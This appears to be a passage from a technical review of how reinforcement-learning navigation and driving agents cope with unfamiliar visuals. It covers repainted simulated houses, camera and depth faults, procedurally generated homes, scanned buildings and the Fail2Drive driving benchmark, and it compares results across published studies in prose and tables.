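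Across 69 altered houses, the colour shift had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the average loss of success. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between repainted houses and the rest, since repaints usually change the colours most and reduce success most. The correlation was 0.37 among houses altered without a repaint and 0.11 among repainted houses. The pixel-by-pixel measure correlated more strongly with the loss of success, at 0.86 overall and 0.62 without repaints.

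The exceptions are so large that either measure is a poor substitute for a test. Replacing the goal object shifted the colours by only about one level, but PPO lost 36 points. Two of the repaints shifted the colours by 8.3 and 8.5 levels, but the agents lost an average of 9 points with one and 31 with the other.

New lighting and a new sky also produced nearly equal shifts, of 5.6 and 5.4 levels, but PPO lost 1 point under the new lighting and 19 under the new sky. The lighting made whole rooms brighter or darker, while the sky tinted them, shifting red by 17.5 levels and blue by only 2.9 in one house. PPO with augmentation, which had trained with random hue shifts, kept 87% success under the new sky.

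### Losses that do not add up

Because the house stays the same, these tests can show whether the effects of several changes add up, which the VISTA driving tests could not. PPO's separate losses from changes to surfaces, lighting, sky, objects and clutter sum to 94 points, which would leave it with no successes. With all five changes together, it lost 64 points and still succeeded about 30% of the time.

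Because an agent can fail an episode only once, overlapping losses always add up to more than the combined loss, even if the changes don't cancel each other out. A fairer prediction assumes that the agent keeps a fixed share of its successes under each change, whatever else has changed. PPO kept 63% of its successes (59/94) with new surfaces and 80% with the new sky. Multiplying all five shares gives an expected success rate of about 27%, close to the actual figure. PPO's losses therefore look roughly independent, although a product of averages over five houses is only an approximation.

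TD-MPC2 shows the opposite pattern, with the changes doing more damage together than their separate effects predict. Its separate losses sum to 34 points, but the combined loss was 45. Multiplying the shares of success it kept under each change predicts a success rate of about 68%, but the actual rate was 54%.

A second experiment shows where this begins. Srivastava and colleagues added the changes in stages, from the mildest to the most harmful:

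| Agent | Unchanged | Clutter, lighting and sky | Objects too | Surfaces too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 94% | 71% | 44% | 29% |
| PPO with augmentation | 93% | 84% | 61% | 34% |
| PPO with I-JEPA | 90% | 87% | 64% | 37% |
| PPO with MAE | 92% | 76% | 58% | 25% |
| PPO with DINOv2 | 92% | 89% | 80% | 66% |
| DreamerV3 | 77% | 80% | 84% | 67% |
| TD-MPC2 | 99% | 88% | 79% | 51% |
| TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 | 99% | 96% | 96% | 83% |

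Testing one factor at a time would have overstated TD-MPC2's robustness. With the surfaces unchanged, the other changes together lowered its score by 20 points, though each alone lowered it by at most 6. In the largest house, it scored at least 93% after each of these changes alone, but only 57% when they were combined.

DreamerV3's apparent improvement as the house becomes less familiar is probably noise. This table includes the agents that never learned their house, and Srivastava and colleagues had to retrain six of the 25 DreamerV3 agents after losing the saved models.

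### What augmentation, encoders and world models added

Augmentation helped PPO handle changes that resembled the augmentations. It raised success by 12 points under the new sky and by 20 with a new goal object, but made no difference on new surfaces, where PPO scored 59% with or without it. The random augmentations alter colours in the same way across the whole image, so during training the agent never sees the same bed against a wall with a different pattern.

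More training made augmentation less useful. After 150,000 steps, the augmented agent had a 47% success rate in houses with new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects, compared with 27% for plain PPO. After 300,000 steps, the rates were 35% and 29%, and the 95% interval for the difference in the two agents' losses included zero. Over the same period, the augmented agent's success rate in its own house rose from 84% to 93%. Further training in one house seems to have made the agent rely more on how that house looked, so the results at 150,000 steps alone would overstate the benefit of augmentation.

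The frozen pretrained encoders differed too much to be treated as one group. After a change of surfaces alone, PPO scored 72% with DINOv2 but only 53% with I-JEPA and 47% with MAE, both below the 59% of the network trained from scratch. I-JEPA and MAE have the same architecture, so comparing them isolates the training objective. The gap between them is not statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study, though it would make sense if an encoder trained to restore pixels, as MAE is, kept more information about a room's surfaces.

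With every change applied, DINOv2 raised PPO's success rate from 29% to 66% and TD-MPC2's from 51% to 83%, the best result in the study. TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 was still vulnerable to some repaints. Repainting alone lowered its success rate by at most 4 percentage points in three houses, but by 12 in another and by 30 in the house with the worst repaint.

These results do not show that planning with a world model helps in itself, because TD-MPC2 and PPO also differ in their learning algorithm, the size of the trained network, image resolution and the number of frames they receive. Even when both use the same DINOv2 features, the learning algorithm and the size of the trained network still differ.

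### The dispute over frozen encoders in world models

An earlier study, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2024), found that frozen encoders did not help world-model agents. The researchers put CLIP, DINOv2 and several other encoders into DreamerV3, and a smaller set into TD-MPC2. The ten tasks included simulated walking, picking up objects with a robot arm, and collecting objects in simple 3D rooms. The agents trained on 80% of the available variations, such as colours, sizes and object positions, and were tested on the remaining 20%. On average, the agents that had trained their own image network did best in those tests.

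Schneider and colleagues think the frozen features contain too little information about reward. A world-model agent learns its policy from predicted rewards, so errors in those predictions can mislead it even when it accurately predicts how objects move. On a pendulum task, an agent's error in predicting reward correlated at −0.66 with its performance across the tasks, compared with −0.22 for its error in predicting the hidden state. Encoders that the team pretrained on images from the tasks themselves also did worse than training from scratch, so unfamiliar training images can't be the whole explanation.

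Jones and colleagues then reproduced the negative result and found a case where it did not hold. They trained DreamerV3 agents to pick up household objects with a simulated robot arm. With new objects in slightly different positions, the agents lost on average only 4.7% of their training score, and those with pretrained encoders did worse than the one trained from scratch. When the team replaced the table's light wood with darker wood, the agent trained from scratch lost 106% of its score, while one with a partly retrained DINOv2 encoder lost 28%.

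A loss above 100% is possible because of how they scale the score:

score = (G_agent − G_random) / (G_max − G_random)

where G is the total reward. An agent that acts at random scores zero, so a negative score means that it did worse than random. On the new table, the agents trained from scratch tended to point the camera away from it.

Results were similar on the CARLA highway. The agent trained from scratch lost 79% of its score under mild changes of weather and light and 87% under severe ones. The agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder lost 6% and 33%.

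Srivastava and colleagues suggest three reasons why their result differs from the earlier study's negative one: the factors in that study varied during training, its scenes looked less like real interiors, and its frozen features reached the agent through a single linear layer. The third reason is weak, because Schneider and colleagues found a negligible difference when they tried several nonlinear layers instead, and Jones and colleagues saw large benefits with a linear layer. The look of the scenes cannot fully explain the difference either, because the robot-arm experiment produced both positive and negative results in the same simulator with the same task.

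That leaves the variation in training as the best explanation. An agent that has practised against many background colours has learned to ignore the background, so a pretrained encoder adds little when a new colour appears. An agent that has seen only one table has no reason to ignore the wood grain, and its only protection is what the encoder learned in pretraining. When Jones and colleagues retrained every layer of the encoders, the encoders lost much of their ability to classify photographs and their agents failed on the new table, which supports this explanation.

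The evidence is thin. The robot-arm comparison has three seeds and one new table texture. The natural next experiment would train agents on several repaints of the same house, then test whether DINOv2 still helps on an unseen repaint. If the explanation is right, most of DINOv2's advantage should disappear.

### Faults in the camera

A faulty camera can also make a familiar scene look strange. In *ROBUSTNAV*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) trained agents in 60 simulated apartments and tested them in 15 others, first with clean images and then with seven kinds of visual fault. The apartments were new in both tests, so the difference between the two scores measures only the effect of the fault.

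The agents had two tasks. In point-goal navigation, the agent knows the coordinates of the goal and has the equivalent of GPS and a compass. In object-goal navigation, it has to find an object such as a television without them. In both tasks the agent must also declare that it has arrived, which Srivastava and colleagues' agents never had to do. The success rates at the highest severity were:

| Fault | Point goal, camera | Point goal, camera and depth | Object goal, camera | Object goal, camera and depth |
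|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 31% | 36% |
| Low light | 94% | 99% | 11% | 22% |
| Motion blur | 96% | 99% | 11% | 20% |
| Cracked lens | 82% | 96% | 7% | 24% |
| Out of focus | 76% | 99% | 5% | 19% |
| Speckle noise | 67% | 99% | 9% | 19% |
| Narrower view | 42% | 89% | 10% | 10% |
| Dirt or water on the lens | 34% | 99% | 7% | 21% |

Low light lowered the camera-only agent's success rate by 4 points when it knew where the goal was, but by 20 points, or about two thirds of its successes, when it had to recognise the goal. An agent given the goal's coordinates only needs to see well enough to avoid the furniture, while one searching for an object must also identify it and know when to stop. Giving the object-goal agent a perfect signal to stop raised its success rate by 7 points with clean images and by 14 when its camera was out of focus and its movements drifted to one side.

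Which camera fault does the most harm also depends on the task. Speckle noise cut a standard image classifier's accuracy from 70% to 8%, while dirt on the lens cut it to 20%. For the point-goal agent, dirt was far worse than noise. Testing an image network on its own is therefore an unreliable way to predict how an agent will cope.

The depth sensor protected the point-goal agent against almost every fault, but these tests introduced faults only in the camera. In practice, the benefit of a second sensor depends on how often both sensors fail at once.

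Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried several remedies on the camera-only point-goal agent. They compared them on four of the faults, not including low light:

| Remedy | Narrower view | Out of focus | Cracked lens | Dirt or water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 76% | 82% | 34% |
| Image augmentation | 72% | 81% | 88% | 24% |
| Adaptation without reward | 51% | 79% | 60% | 61% |
| More training with reward | 73% | 97% | 97% | 92% |

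Augmentation, the only zero-shot remedy in the table, consisted of random crops, shifts and colour changes. It recovered about half of the performance lost to a narrower view, probably because cropping also narrows the view, but it made the agent perform worse with a dirty lens.

The agent adapted without reward over about 166,000 steps with the faulty camera. During these steps, it learned to predict whether the image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, a task that needs no information about the goal. This recovered 42% of the performance lost to a dirty lens but reduced performance further with a cracked one. A related method, in which the agent predicts its own last action from two successive images, cut success from 98% to 37% even with a working camera.

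Training with ordinary RL on the faulty camera, for the same number of steps, recovered nearly all the loss from three of the faults, which suggests the images still contained most of the information. But the agent stayed at 73% with a narrower view, which removes part of the scene.

### Faulty cameras and depth sensors in newer agents

Agents built on large pretrained models still have these weaknesses. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such agents in 3D scans of buildings they had not seen before. NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav follow written directions, while WMNav, L3MVN, PSL and VLFM search for a named object. The benchmark has eight camera faults, four depth faults and several ways of garbling the instructions. Its low-light test darkens the finished image unevenly, as if a lamp lit one side of the room, and a harsher version adds the grain that a real sensor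 produces in the dark.

Low light with grain caused the steepest average drop in success for agents that rely on a camera alone, about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL. (It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative drops.) The success rate of VLFM, which also uses depth, changed by a couple of points at most in low light. Jiang and colleagues credit this to its BLIP-2 encoder, the same kind that did best in the VISTA driving tests. But VLFM also builds its map from depth, so its steadiness can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

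That reliance on depth hurt VLFM and L3MVN when random noise affected the depth sensor instead of the camera. VLFM's success fell from 50% to 0 and L3MVN's from 50% to 2%. WMNav also uses depth, but its success fell only from 55% to 49%, apparently because it makes most of its decisions from camera images and uses depth only to place things in space.

Jiang and colleagues summarise robustness by the share of an agent's clean performance that it keeps, averaged over K faults:

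retention = (1/K) × Σ (success with fault k / success with clean input)

They tested remedies for sensor faults only on ETPNav, which completes 65% of its routes with clean input:

| Remedy | Retention, camera faults | Retention, depth faults | Success, low light | Success, low light with grain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault each frame | 89% | 67% | 62% | 58% |
| Augmentation, one fault per episode | 92% | 72% | 62% | 55% |
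| Augmentation, more of the hardest faults | 93% | 73% | 59% | 64% |
| Augmentation, stronger faults | 94% | 75% | 62% | 60% |
| Learning from an augmented teacher | 93% | 85% | 61% | 55% |
| Adapters | 33% | 89% | 22% | 30% |

Adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into an otherwise frozen network, raised retention under depth faults from 62% to 89%. Under camera faults, however, they seem to have harmed the agent, since it completed only 22% of routes in low light. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the camera's image network. The best compromise in the table is learning from a teacher, where a network already trained on faulty input guides a student's actions and internal features.

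Augmentation trained ETPNav on the same types of fault that the benchmark tests, so these high scores do not show that the agent can handle faults it has never met. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had advised researchers not to train on the faults they test, and their own augmentation, which followed that rule, recovered much less. The retention scores also use the original agent's 65% as the clean score, so they would not show whether a remedy made the agent worse with a working camera.

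A small laboratory trial on a real robot showed the same trend as the simulations. ETPNav needed 25 steps to reach its goal with clean images and 50 in low light with grain. After augmentation it needed 42. Uni-NaVid, which has no depth sensor, also took 25 steps with clean images but never reached the goal in low light with grain.

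## Houses the agent has never entered

Agents can find their way through houses they have never entered, but they do better when given the goal's coordinates than when they have to search for a named object, such as a bed or a mug. With coordinates, an agent can reach the goal 97% of the time after training in only 72 buildings. Agents searching for objects fail far more often, even after training in 10,000. Training in more houses usually improves both kinds of agent, although most experiments that add houses also change the surfaces or the amount of training.

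### How ProcTHOR builds a house

Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, describe a program that made 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation. Professional artists spent about 320 hours making ten houses for the same project. The program works in eight steps:

1. Pick one of 16 hand-written plans, which list the rooms (between one and ten), their relative sizes and which of them must connect.
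2. Draw the outline as a rectangle and cut up to ten smaller rectangles out of its corners. For n rooms, each side is usually a random whole number between 3√n − 1.5 and 3√n + 1.5. The program then enlarges the whole plan by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2, so a four-room house ends up 8 to 15 m along each side.
3. Split the outline into zones, such as a sleeping area and a living area, and split each zone into rooms.
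4. Add doors. A kitchen and a living room may share an open gap instead.
5. Choose wall materials from 40 paint colours and 122 textures such as brick, and floor materials from a list of 55.
6. Place a sun, a lamp near each ceiling and one of 22 skies, most of them at midday and a few at dusk.
7. Furnish each room by repeatedly taking a free rectangle of floor, usually the largest, and filling it with something that fits and suits the room. Some objects come in groups, such as a table with chairs. Windows, pictures and small items follow.
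8. Check that the agent can reach every room, and start again if it can't.

The furniture comes from 1,633 models of 108 types. When a type has more than five models, the program keeps about a third of them out of the training houses. A held-out house can therefore contain a sofa the agent has never seen as well as a new layout. But the rules for placing furniture stay the same. Fridges never stand in bathrooms and bedrooms nearly always have beds, so an agent can learn where to look.

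### From 10 training houses to 10,000

Deitke and colleagues trained RL agents to find 16 kinds of object using a colour camera and a frozen CLIP encoder. To succeed, the agent has to stop within 1 m of the object, with the object in view, and signal that it has finished. Four agents trained in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 generated houses. Their zero-shot success rates in homes from other sources were:

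| Training houses | Single rooms (AI2-iTHOR) | Apartments (RoboTHOR) | Large artist-built houses (ArchitecTHOR) | Scanned homes (HM3D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.7% | 8.5% | 11.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 18.6% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | 33.1% | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 64.9% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 9.7% |

In the single rooms and the apartments, success rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training houses and had not levelled off at 10,000. Deitke and colleagues conclude that performance improves with the number of houses, but the results in the other two columns are less regular. In scanned homes, the agent trained in 10,000 houses did no better than the one trained in 100. The dip in the artist-built houses means little, because that test set has only five houses.

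The most direct test would use the other 2,000 houses that Deitke and colleagues generated for validation and testing, but they do not give these four agents' success rates in those houses. Every test in the table changes both the style and the layout of the house, so the drop from training cannot be put down to the layout alone.

A comparison of two agents with nearly the same network gives further evidence that training in generated houses helps. An earlier agent, trained in RoboTHOR's apartments, succeeded in 47% of its tests in unseen RoboTHOR apartments. Deitke and colleagues' main agent, trained in generated houses, succeeded in 55% without having seen any RoboTHOR apartment, and in 65% after further training in RoboTHOR's 60 training apartments. Its 423 million steps of training may account for some of its lead.

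Results on other household tasks were mixed. When the task was to carry objects to given coordinates with a robot arm, an agent trained in generated houses succeeded 38% of the time in hand-built rooms, compared with 29% for an agent trained in hand-built rooms. When the task was to put a disturbed room back in order, an agent trained in generated houses succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for one trained in the benchmark's own rooms.

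Scanned homes were the hardest test for the main agent, which found the object only 9% of the time. After about 220 million steps of further training in 80 scanned homes, its success rate rose to 53%. Two other entries in the same competition scored 52% and 54%, so practice in generated houses gave it no clear advantage in success rate. Deitke and colleagues also tried a larger network that trained in bigger generated houses and searched only for the six kinds of object in the test. It reached only 13% before training in any scans, so neither house size nor the main agent's longer list of objects seems to explain most of the failure.

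### Training in one set of scans and testing in another

In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained and tested agents in scans of real buildings, which avoided the jump from artificial houses to real ones. The scans came from two datasets, Gibson and Matterport3D, and the Matterport3D buildings tend to be larger. Each agent had the goal's coordinates and its own position, and it had to stop within 20 cm of the goal. All the agents trained for 75 million steps, and every test took place in a building they had not seen in training.

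The score is success weighted by path length (SPL). With S equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l the length of the shortest route and p the length of the agent's route, each episode scores

SPL = S × l / max(p, l)

An agent that walks 12 m to a goal 10 m away scores 0.83. The average scores were:

| What the agent sees | Trained and tested in Gibson | Trained in Gibson, tested in Matterport3D | Trained and tested in Matterport3D |
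|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Colour and depth | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Depth | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The depth-only agent did best everywhere, outperforming even the agent with both depth and colour. Savva and colleagues think this is because depth directly shows where there is room to move, whereas colours vary so much between houses that an agent can easily learn details specific to its training buildings.

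The paper also concludes that only agents with depth generalise well from one set of buildings to the other, but the scores support a weaker claim. The depth agent's score fell by 14% from Gibson to Matterport3D, and the colour agent's fell by 13%. The colour agent's score had little room to fall, since in Gibson it was only slightly higher than the 0.42 scored by an agent with no camera.

Much of the drop may come from Matterport3D's larger buildings. A conventional robotics program that builds a map as it goes scored 0.51 in Gibson and 0.39 in Matterport3D. This 24% drop can't be due to a change from familiar to unfamiliar buildings, because the program needs no training.

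Agents trained in Gibson outperformed agents trained in Matterport3D even in Matterport3D's test buildings, whichever sensors they had. Savva and colleagues suggest that Gibson's shorter routes let an agent reach the goal by chance more often early in training, so it starts learning sooner. With only 75 million training steps, easier routes apparently helped more than training in the same kind of building used for the test.

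### Near-perfect navigation to given coordinates

*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) removed that limit by training for 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years at one step per second. Training used PPO and took under three days on 64 graphics processors. Each processor gathers experience from four copies of the agent in different environments and computes an update to the network. The processors then average their updates and all apply the result, so every step of learning draws on many environments. Once most processors have finished gathering experience, the rest stop early.

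With depth and known coordinates, Wijmans and colleagues' agents failed in as few as 1 in 1,000 validation episodes in unseen buildings. The best SPL (success weighted by path length) was 0.97 on the validation buildings and 0.95 on the test buildings, so the agents took nearly the shortest possible routes without a map. The researchers suspect that the agents had learned regularities in how homes and offices are laid out.

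Knowing the direction of the goal accounts for some of this success, but mostly on short routes. An agent without a camera managed short routes by turning towards the goal and walking straight. On routes of 20 to 25 m, its SPL was about 0.3, compared with 0.95 for the agent with depth input.

The colour agent nearly caught up with a depth agent that used the same image network. It reached 99.1% of its validation goals with an SPL of 0.93, compared with 99.9% and 0.96 for the depth agent. Agents can therefore navigate better from colour images than the weak results after 75 million steps suggested. Wijmans and colleagues changed the image network, the number of training buildings and the length of training, among other things, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

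They also compared sets of training buildings using the same network and depth input:

| Training buildings | Validation success | Test success | Test SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 from Gibson | 96.7% | 97.0% | 0.917 |
| The same 72, plus 90 from Matterport3D | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.941 |
| 332 from Gibson, including poor scans | 99.4% | 98.2% | 0.944 |

Training in more buildings removed most of the remaining failures, but agents trained in 332 buildings did no better than those trained in 162. The 90 Matterport3D buildings were larger and better scanned than most of the others, which may have made up for their smaller number. Adding poor scans to the training set still improved results in tests on good scans. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that mixing good and bad scans made the agents more robust.

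### Why a named object is harder to find

An agent given the coordinates of its goal knows which way to go before it has seen anything, but an agent looking for a bed may have to search room by room. If the bed is equally likely to be in any of N rooms, the agent enters an average of (N + 1)/2 rooms to find it, or 4.5 in an eight-room house. Knowing that beds are usually in bedrooms shortens the search, but the agent first has to recognise a bedroom from the hallway.

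To find a named object, the agent must search the house while remembering where it has been, recognise the object and stop in the right place. If it manages each step 80% of the time, and the three are independent, it succeeds in only 51% of episodes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' camera-only agents almost always reached coordinates they were given but found a named object in fewer than a third of episodes. Telling the agents exactly when to stop helped only a little, so most of the failures came earlier.

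An agent that cannot track its own position struggles to reach a goal even when it knows the goal's coordinates. Without GPS and a compass, Wijmans and colleagues' agent trained on colour images had an SPL of zero after 100 million steps and only 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

Recent agents built on large pretrained models still miss many objects. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the search agents WMNav and VLFM succeeded only about half the time, even without sensor faults. That is close to the 53% Deitke and colleagues reported in 2022, but the tests may have used different buildings and objects, so comparing them doesn't measure progress since then.

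### Learning to explore before learning to search

*Remember to be Curious* (2026) describes an agent that learned to explore buildings before it had anything to look for. It trained for 110 million steps in 800 scanned homes from HM3D, with a reward for finding new views. During training, the system builds a 3D model of everything the agent has seen so far and uses it to predict the next image. The agent earns 0.5 points when the prediction error is above a threshold, which usually means it has reached somewhere new, and loses a little otherwise. At test time the agent has no 3D model and sees only colour images.

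In 100 unseen HM3D homes, the agent saw 56.5% of the reachable surfaces within 256 steps. The best of four comparison agents, which also had depth input, saw 52.7%. By 1,024 steps the two were almost level, at 74.9% and 74.6%. In 86 Gibson buildings, mostly offices, the agent covered 82.4%. All five agents covered more of Gibson than of HM3D, so the Gibson buildings are probably easier to cover, and the agent's higher score there does not rule out a loss of performance from the change of dataset.

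Performance depended on memory as well as training data. Agents that could use only a few past images explored less and tended to circle the same places. Even after training in many houses, an agent can fail in an unseen one because it forgets where it has been.

Practice at exploring also helped with later goals. One agent explored for 110 million steps, then spent 8 million learning to find the place shown in a photograph. Another spent all 118 million steps learning to find such places. The agent that had explored first found the places more reliably in unseen homes, while the other mostly wandered. Both trained for the same number of steps in homes from the same dataset, so more practice or more buildings can't explain the difference.

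The agent also explored two AI-generated worlds from the company World Labs, a hobbit village and a spaceship, without further training. It followed corridors, found doorways and collided only two and three times, respectively, in 256 steps. The demonstration was small, with no coverage score and no other agent for comparison. Few collisions are weak evidence of exploration, because an agent that turned on the spot would have none.

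### Layouts, surfaces and practice

Adding houses can change the layouts, the surfaces and the amount of training all at once. The main experiments control for these in different ways:

| Experiment | Layouts | Surfaces | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deitke and colleagues, 10 to 10,000 houses | Vary | Vary | Not fixed |
| Wijmans and colleagues, 72 to 332 buildings | Vary | Colours and textures invisible to the depth agent | Apparently equal |
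| Savva and colleagues, Gibson or Matterport3D | Vary | Vary, but invisible to the depth agent | Equal |
| Srivastava and colleagues, one house repainted | Fixed | Vary | Equal |

Much of the benefit of training in more houses could come from seeing more surfaces. Srivastava and colleagues' agents lost 28 points on average when a familiar house was repainted, so an agent trained in ten houses might fail in an eleventh just because its walls look different.

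But surfaces cannot explain the whole of ProcTHOR's scaling result, because the generator runs out of new ones. If it picks m times at random from K materials, the expected number of different materials is

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^m)

If houses average four rooms, each one involves about three picks of wall material, because 35% of houses use the same material throughout. Half the picks come from the 40 paints and half from the 122 textures. Ten houses would then contain about 26 of the 162 wall materials, 100 houses about 125, and 1,000 houses practically all of them. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 houses added almost no new wall materials, yet success rose by 10 to 12 points in three of the test sets and by 5 in the fourth. That gain must have come from something else, such as new layouts, new combinations of familiar materials and furniture, or longer training.

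Training in extra scanned buildings cut the failure rate of Wijmans and colleagues' depth agents from 3.0% to 0.4%. Depth images don't show paint or wallpaper, so the agents must have benefited from the buildings' shapes, their furniture or the faults in the scans.

The amount of practice is harder to rule out as an explanation. Deitke and colleagues trained each agent until it succeeded in 80% of its training episodes. An agent trained in ten houses can memorise them and probably reaches that rate sooner, so the agents with more houses probably also had more practice. Training every agent for the same number of steps would make a fairer comparison, although extra practice in a few houses can also make an agent more dependent on how they look, as seems to have happened to Srivastava and colleagues' augmented agent. Experiments with mazes and video games, described later, can vary the number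 of training levels much more easily.

For navigation to known coordinates, training length and network size seem to have mattered more than the number of training buildings. Savva and colleagues' depth agent had an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 0.79 in unseen Gibson buildings. Wijmans and colleagues reached 0.92 with a larger network, up to 33 times as many training steps and what appear to be the same 72 training buildings, though the two studies may have used different test episodes. Adding 90 buildings raised the SPL only to 0.94.

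The kind of house can also matter more than the number. After learning from 10,000 generated houses, an agent gained 44 points at finding objects in scanned homes from further training in 80 scans. Similarly, training in more towns improved Toromanoff and colleagues' driving agents only when they were tested in the European-style town.

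## Familiar roads with unfamiliar objects

Driving systems that handle CARLA's standard hazards well often fail when a single object on the same road changes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned systems on pairs of routes that differ by one change. The changes lowered success rates by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. A privileged planner, which reads the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of using a camera, had the largest relative loss. Poor vision therefore cannot explain all of the losses.

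### The same road, driven twice

Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA's Town 13, a map of about 100 km² with suburbs, industrial areas and countryside. The routes average 219 m. Both routes in a pair follow the same stretch of road with the same traffic settings. One uses only situations that CARLA already includes, and the other introduces a change from one of 17 classes. The classes fall into four categories, according to what the car should do:

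- steer around something unfamiliar, such as a car parked at an odd angle, a construction site with parts missing or a new kind of obstacle;
- slow down or stop, as when an animal crosses the road in place of a pedestrian or stickers cover part of a stop sign;
- do something new, such as waiting at a completely blocked road or following people who are walking in the lane;
- carry on as normal, as with a construction site in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop.

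An overall score can't distinguish a system that drives badly everywhere from one that drives well until something changes. TransFuser++ (TF++), which uses a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), scored only 33 out of 100 at complete construction sites and 0 at sites without their main warning sign. Because it already drove badly at complete sites, the 0 doesn't show that it depends completely on the sign. PlanT 2.0, the privileged planner, scored 100 at complete sites and 0 on the same roads when the cones were missing, so the missing cones clearly caused its failure.

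Like reusing the same starting points, pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If a and b are a system's scores on the two routes of a pair, then

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2 Cov(a, b)

A sharp bend or heavy traffic tends to lower both scores, which makes the covariance positive and the difference less noisy.

In eight of the 17 classes, the changed route replaces or alters something already in the matched route, such as a pedestrian who becomes a deer. In the other nine, it adds something. For example, the matched route for a blocked road has no obstacle, so the performance of a system that had never learned to stop for any blockage would drop as much as that of one that stops only for familiar ones.

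### What the systems lost

A run succeeds if the car finishes in time without an infraction. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

combined = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

Each system drove the routes with three seeds. In the table, the score on the matched routes comes before the arrow and the score on the changed routes after it:

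| System | Input | Driving score | Success rate | Combined score | Relative change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 → 24.5 | 39.1% → 31.4% | 30.3 → 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 → 44.0 | 36.3% → 27.6% | 41.2 → 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0% → 46.0% | 52.5 → 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7% → 56.7% | 72.4 → 61.5 | −15.1% |
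| SimLingo | One camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3% → 55.0% | 80.9 → 62.2 | −23.1% |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5% → 61.1% | 80.8 → 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 87.8 → 73.3 | 85.0% → 58.0% | 86.4 → 64.8 | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator data | 95.6 → 94.0 | 97.0% → 95.3% | 96.3 → 94.6 | −1.7% |

The success rate of SimLingo, a vision-language model that can describe the scene as it drives, fell by 24.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 30.6%. Its failures rose from 21% of runs to 45%. Treating the 100 pairs, rather than the 300 runs, as the sample gives a rough 95% interval of 12 to 37 points for the loss. Orion's 6-point loss could be chance, but all seven learned systems got worse, which suggests that it isn't.

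The success rate is easier to interpret than the driving score. TCP's average driving score is lower than its success rate, which could not happen if every successful run scored 100, as a run without infractions should. Some penalty, perhaps for driving slowly, must lower the driving score without counting as a failure.

Small losses among the weaker systems mean little, because those systems had less to lose. When obstacles became unfamiliar, UniAD's combined score for steering around them rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore concentrate on the four learned systems that drove well on the matched routes. The table below gives their combined scores on the changed routes, with the relative change from the matched routes in brackets:

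| What the car should do | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TF++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| Slow or stop | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
| New behaviour | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |
| Carry on | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |

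### Blocked roads, printed roads and animals

On the fully blocked routes, trucks, vans or hay bales close the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score there. TF++ lost the least, 26.7%, but it did not stop reliably either. In one run it detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

None of the four systems succeeded when a large wall blocked the road, though all had scored close to 100 on the same roads without it. In four of the five test cases, the wall is printed with a full-size picture of a road. SimLingo planned a path along one of these printed roads and identified a vehicle in the picture. But the pictures can't be the only cause of the failures, because every system also failed at the fifth wall, which is plain brick. TF++ also had lidar, which measures distance regardless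 of what is printed on a surface, and PlanT 2.0 does not use a camera.

People walking in the lane caused problems even though every system had encountered pedestrians before. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit a pedestrian in 87% of runs. Its written descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that was not there, which suggests that it had learned to follow vehicles but not people.

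The four systems failed in almost every attempt to steer around unfamiliar kinds of obstacles. Their combined scores ranged from 11 to 23, even though many of the objects were large and in plain view. TF++'s lidar picked up obstacles that the system then failed to mark as objects.

Animals crossing the road caused less trouble. TF++ and HiP-AD were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look more like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to place its detection box around the legs. These systems seem to have learned to recognise the shape of a pedestrian more than living things in general. Similarly, one of Srivastava and colleagues' agents seems to have learned to look for one particular fridge.

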